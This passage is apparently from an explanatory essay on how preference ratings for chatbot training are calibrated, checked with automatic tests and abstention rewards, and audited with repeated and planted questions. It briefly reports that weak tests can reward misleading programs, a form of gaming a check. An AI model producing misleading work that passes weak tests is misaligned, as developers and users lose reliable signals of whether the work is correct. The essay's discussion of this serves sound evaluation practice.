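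P(document passes criterion c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ_c(θ − β_c)))

where θ is the document's quality on the common scale, β_c is the difficulty of the criterion, and γ_c is how sharply it separates good documents from bad ones. For each search, they shifted and stretched the Bradley-Terry scores to fit the answers to the five questions. The order of the documents stayed the same, but their scores became comparable across searches.

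To check the judge, 46 people with at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant subject gave 7,080 grades. Calibration raised the correlation between a search's average score and its average human grade from 0.54 to 0.80. For individual documents, the calibrated scores matched the average human grades (0.79) about as well as a second panel of people did (0.77).

That is a strong result for relevance, but none of the five questions is about whether the document is true. A thorough and direct article claiming that Sydney is the capital of Australia could pass all five. So people still have to decide what goes into a rubric, and a judge will apply a badly chosen criterion as consistently as a good one. In tests on another collection, Schmidt and colleagues found that the choice among fifteen variants of their rubric rarely mattered, unless the criteria ignored the query or were all very easy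 or all very hard. Criteria for a chatbot's tone or politics would surely be more contentious than criteria for relevance.

A developer also has to validate the judge on the kind of answer it will score. AI judges tend to penalise hedges and may lean slightly towards crowd raters' choices, so high agreement with a crowd can mean that the judge also favours confident errors. A better test would include wrong answers that the crowd accepted and experts rejected.

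### Automatic checks and justified abstention

Verifiable rewards remove the need for raters' taste when a program can check the answer. A calculator can confirm a sum, and a set of tests can check a program. But somebody has to choose the tests, and tests that are too easy can reward misleading programs, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Automatic checks are no help in deciding whether to tell a grieving person a joke, and little help with a historical question whose answer depends on how historians interpret the evidence.

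The developer also has to choose the size of the penalty for wrong answers, which Kalai and colleagues proposed adding to benchmarks. If a wrong answer loses k points, while a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, a model that is right with probability p gains by guessing only when

p − k(1 − p) > 0, that is, p > k/(1 + k)

With a wrong-answer penalty of k = 3, guessing raises a chatbot's expected score only if its answer is more than 75% likely to be right. With k = 19, the threshold is 95%. A penalty of 3 might suit a pub quiz, and 19 a question about drug doses. The threshold follows from k, but whoever sets k has to judge how much harm a wrong answer could do.

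Developers can more easily reward a justified "I don't know" if they control the evidence. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. They took 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a passage that answers it. In some versions, they put that passage among nine irrelevant ones. In others, they removed it, so the right response was to say that the evidence was insufficient.

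Four language models answered the questions, and an AI judge assessed the answers. When the passage was present, the researchers' rule ranked attempts above abstentions, then supported claims above unsupported ones, then correct answers above incorrect ones, and finally complete answers above incomplete ones. When the passage was missing, the rule ranked abstentions above all attempts. This gave 1,220 usable pairs of answers.

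Training on these pairs barely helped at first. A model with about 8 billion parameters picked the better legal answer 59.3% of the time before training and 61.9% afterwards (guessing would give 50%). Abstentions are usually much shorter than answers, so length could interfere with what the model learned. After the researchers rewrote the abstentions and the rejected answers to make their lengths more similar, accuracy rose to 81.8%. Adding general pairs from another dataset raised it to 84.9%.

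Some of the improvement transferred to American housing law, where accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. The untrained model had answered "yes" to nearly every question, so it got all the "yes" questions right and almost none of the "no" questions. On American bar exam questions, the gain of 4.3 percentage points was well within the margin of error.

One drawback of this method is that a model can lose a comparison for giving a correct answer from memory when the passage is missing. Lawyers may want this because they need to cite an authority, but it would irritate people asking a chatbot for the capital of France. Franzone and colleagues also didn't have lawyers check the AI judge's labels. When they rebuilt the pairs using other AI judges' labels, 91.7% of the preferences stayed the same and only 1.2% reversed, but different judges could make the same legal mistakes. The researchers tested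 only how well the trained models choose between answers, not whether they write better ones.

### Which answers should people judge?

A developer can divide the rating work between people and models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes combining labels from both as a way to use their complementary strengths. In an invented example, an AI judge is right on 90% of 700 routine pairs of answers and 60% of 300 difficult ones, while human raters are right on 75% and 80%. The judge alone gets 810 of the 1,000 pairs right, and the raters alone get 765. If the judge takes the routine pairs and the raters take the difficult ones, they get 870 right, and the developer pays for human ratings on only 300 pairs.

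It is hard to know in advance which pairs need human review. An AI judge's confidence is an unreliable guide if the judge is confidently wrong about the same things as the raters. McAleese and colleagues had some success by sending people the answers whose critiques had the highest reward-model scores. Reviewers then found more real problems and fewer invented ones. But a developer who checks only flagged answers won't learn what the critic misses, so people should also rate some answers picked at random.

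Questions of value also need people, because even a perfect prediction of the majority's choice doesn't settle what the chatbot should do.

### Auditing a small rating project

Developers can detect most of these problems only if they plan for them before collecting ratings. Suppose a small company hires 60 raters to compare answers from its chatbot. It has 1,600 pairs and wants three people to judge each, which makes 4,800 judgements, or 80 per rater. To audit the ratings, the company gives each rater another 20 repeated pairs and 20 planted questions, bringing the total to 7,200 judgements. The results below are invented.

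The company writes its stopping rules before it sees any results. It also shuffles the order of the answers, so that raters who tend to choose the one on the left don't favour a particular version of the chatbot.

In a later session, each rater sees 20 pairs they have already rated, ten in the original order and ten with the answers swapped. Raters repeat their choice 81% of the time in the original order and 72% when the answers are swapped. The swap is essential because a rater who always picks the answer on the left would repeat every choice in the original order and none after a swap. If consistency after a swap isn't clearly above 50%, the company should not use the data. At 72%, with 600 judgements, the ratings are noisy but usable.

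Each of the 20 planted questions has one right answer, confirmed by an expert, and one wrong answer. The wrong answers should be real chatbot mistakes where possible, because invented mistakes can differ from real ones. The bugs that McAleese and colleagues planted, for instance, were harder to find and more serious than natural ones. The company writes a plain and a hedged version of every answer, which gives four combinations. Each rater sees each question once and each combination five times, for a total of 300 judgements per combination.

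| Right answer | Wrong answer | Choices of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Hedged | 90% |
| Plain | Plain | 78% |
| Hedged | Hedged | 76% |
| Hedged | Plain | 46% |

These raters can usually recognise the right answer when the answers are worded similarly, but they favour a plain wrong answer over a hedged right one. If a chatbot started out giving both answers equally often, a 54–46 vote for the plain wrong answer would, at β = 0.1, make it give that answer about five times as often as the hedged right one.

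The company should train on the factual comparisons only if raters clearly prefer the right answer even when it is hedged and the wrong one is not. If ρ is 0.05, the 300 judgements count as 250 independent ones and the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so raters would have to prefer the right answer at least 57% of the time. They preferred it 46% of the time, so the data fails this test. That margin accounts only for the choice of raters, so the company should also look at each question separately in case two or three of them caused the failure.

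If raters had instead chosen the right answer only 45% of the time when both versions were stated plainly, hedging wouldn't be the main problem. The raters would need sources, more time or more knowledge of the subject.

After a failed test, the company shouldn't just keep the raters who did well. Each rater saw only five questions in which only the right answer was hedged. If all 60 raters had the same 46% chance of getting each of these right, about eight would get four or five right by luck, and they would do no better than the others in future. It is better to change the task, for example by adding sources, and test again with new questions.

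Planted questions don't work for matters of taste. Chai, Sun and Zhang (2024) point out in *Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* that many common methods for checking crowd work assume a single true answer, while open-ended tasks often have several acceptable ones. If a company marks raters down for preferring the "wrong" poem, it is only testing whether they share its taste. For such pairs, it can use the repeats and check how the three raters' votes split.

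**Individual labels.** The company stores each vote with a random code that identifies the rater, the time, the order of the answers and the version of the guidelines. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets often include timestamps but less reliably identify raters, and they usually lack records of breaks, workload and what raters saw beforehand. With these details, which a dataset of majority votes would hide, the company can check whether choices drift during a session, whether a few people cause most of the failures, and how large ρ is.

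Finally, the company reports how it recruited and screened the 60 raters, along with their countries, languages, ages and relevant expertise. It also reports their pay and time per pair, how many people it removed and why, and the share of work done by the busiest five. If all 60 are graduates from one country, their ratings may still be fine for choosing the clearer explanation of compound interest. But the company should not use them to decide how the chatbot talks about religion in the other countries where it sells the product, even if the raters did well on the other checks.

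The audit's 2,400 judgements are a third of the total here, which is a lot for a small project. But the number of checks needn't grow with the dataset. In a project with 48,000 ordinary judgements, the same audit would be about 5% of the total.
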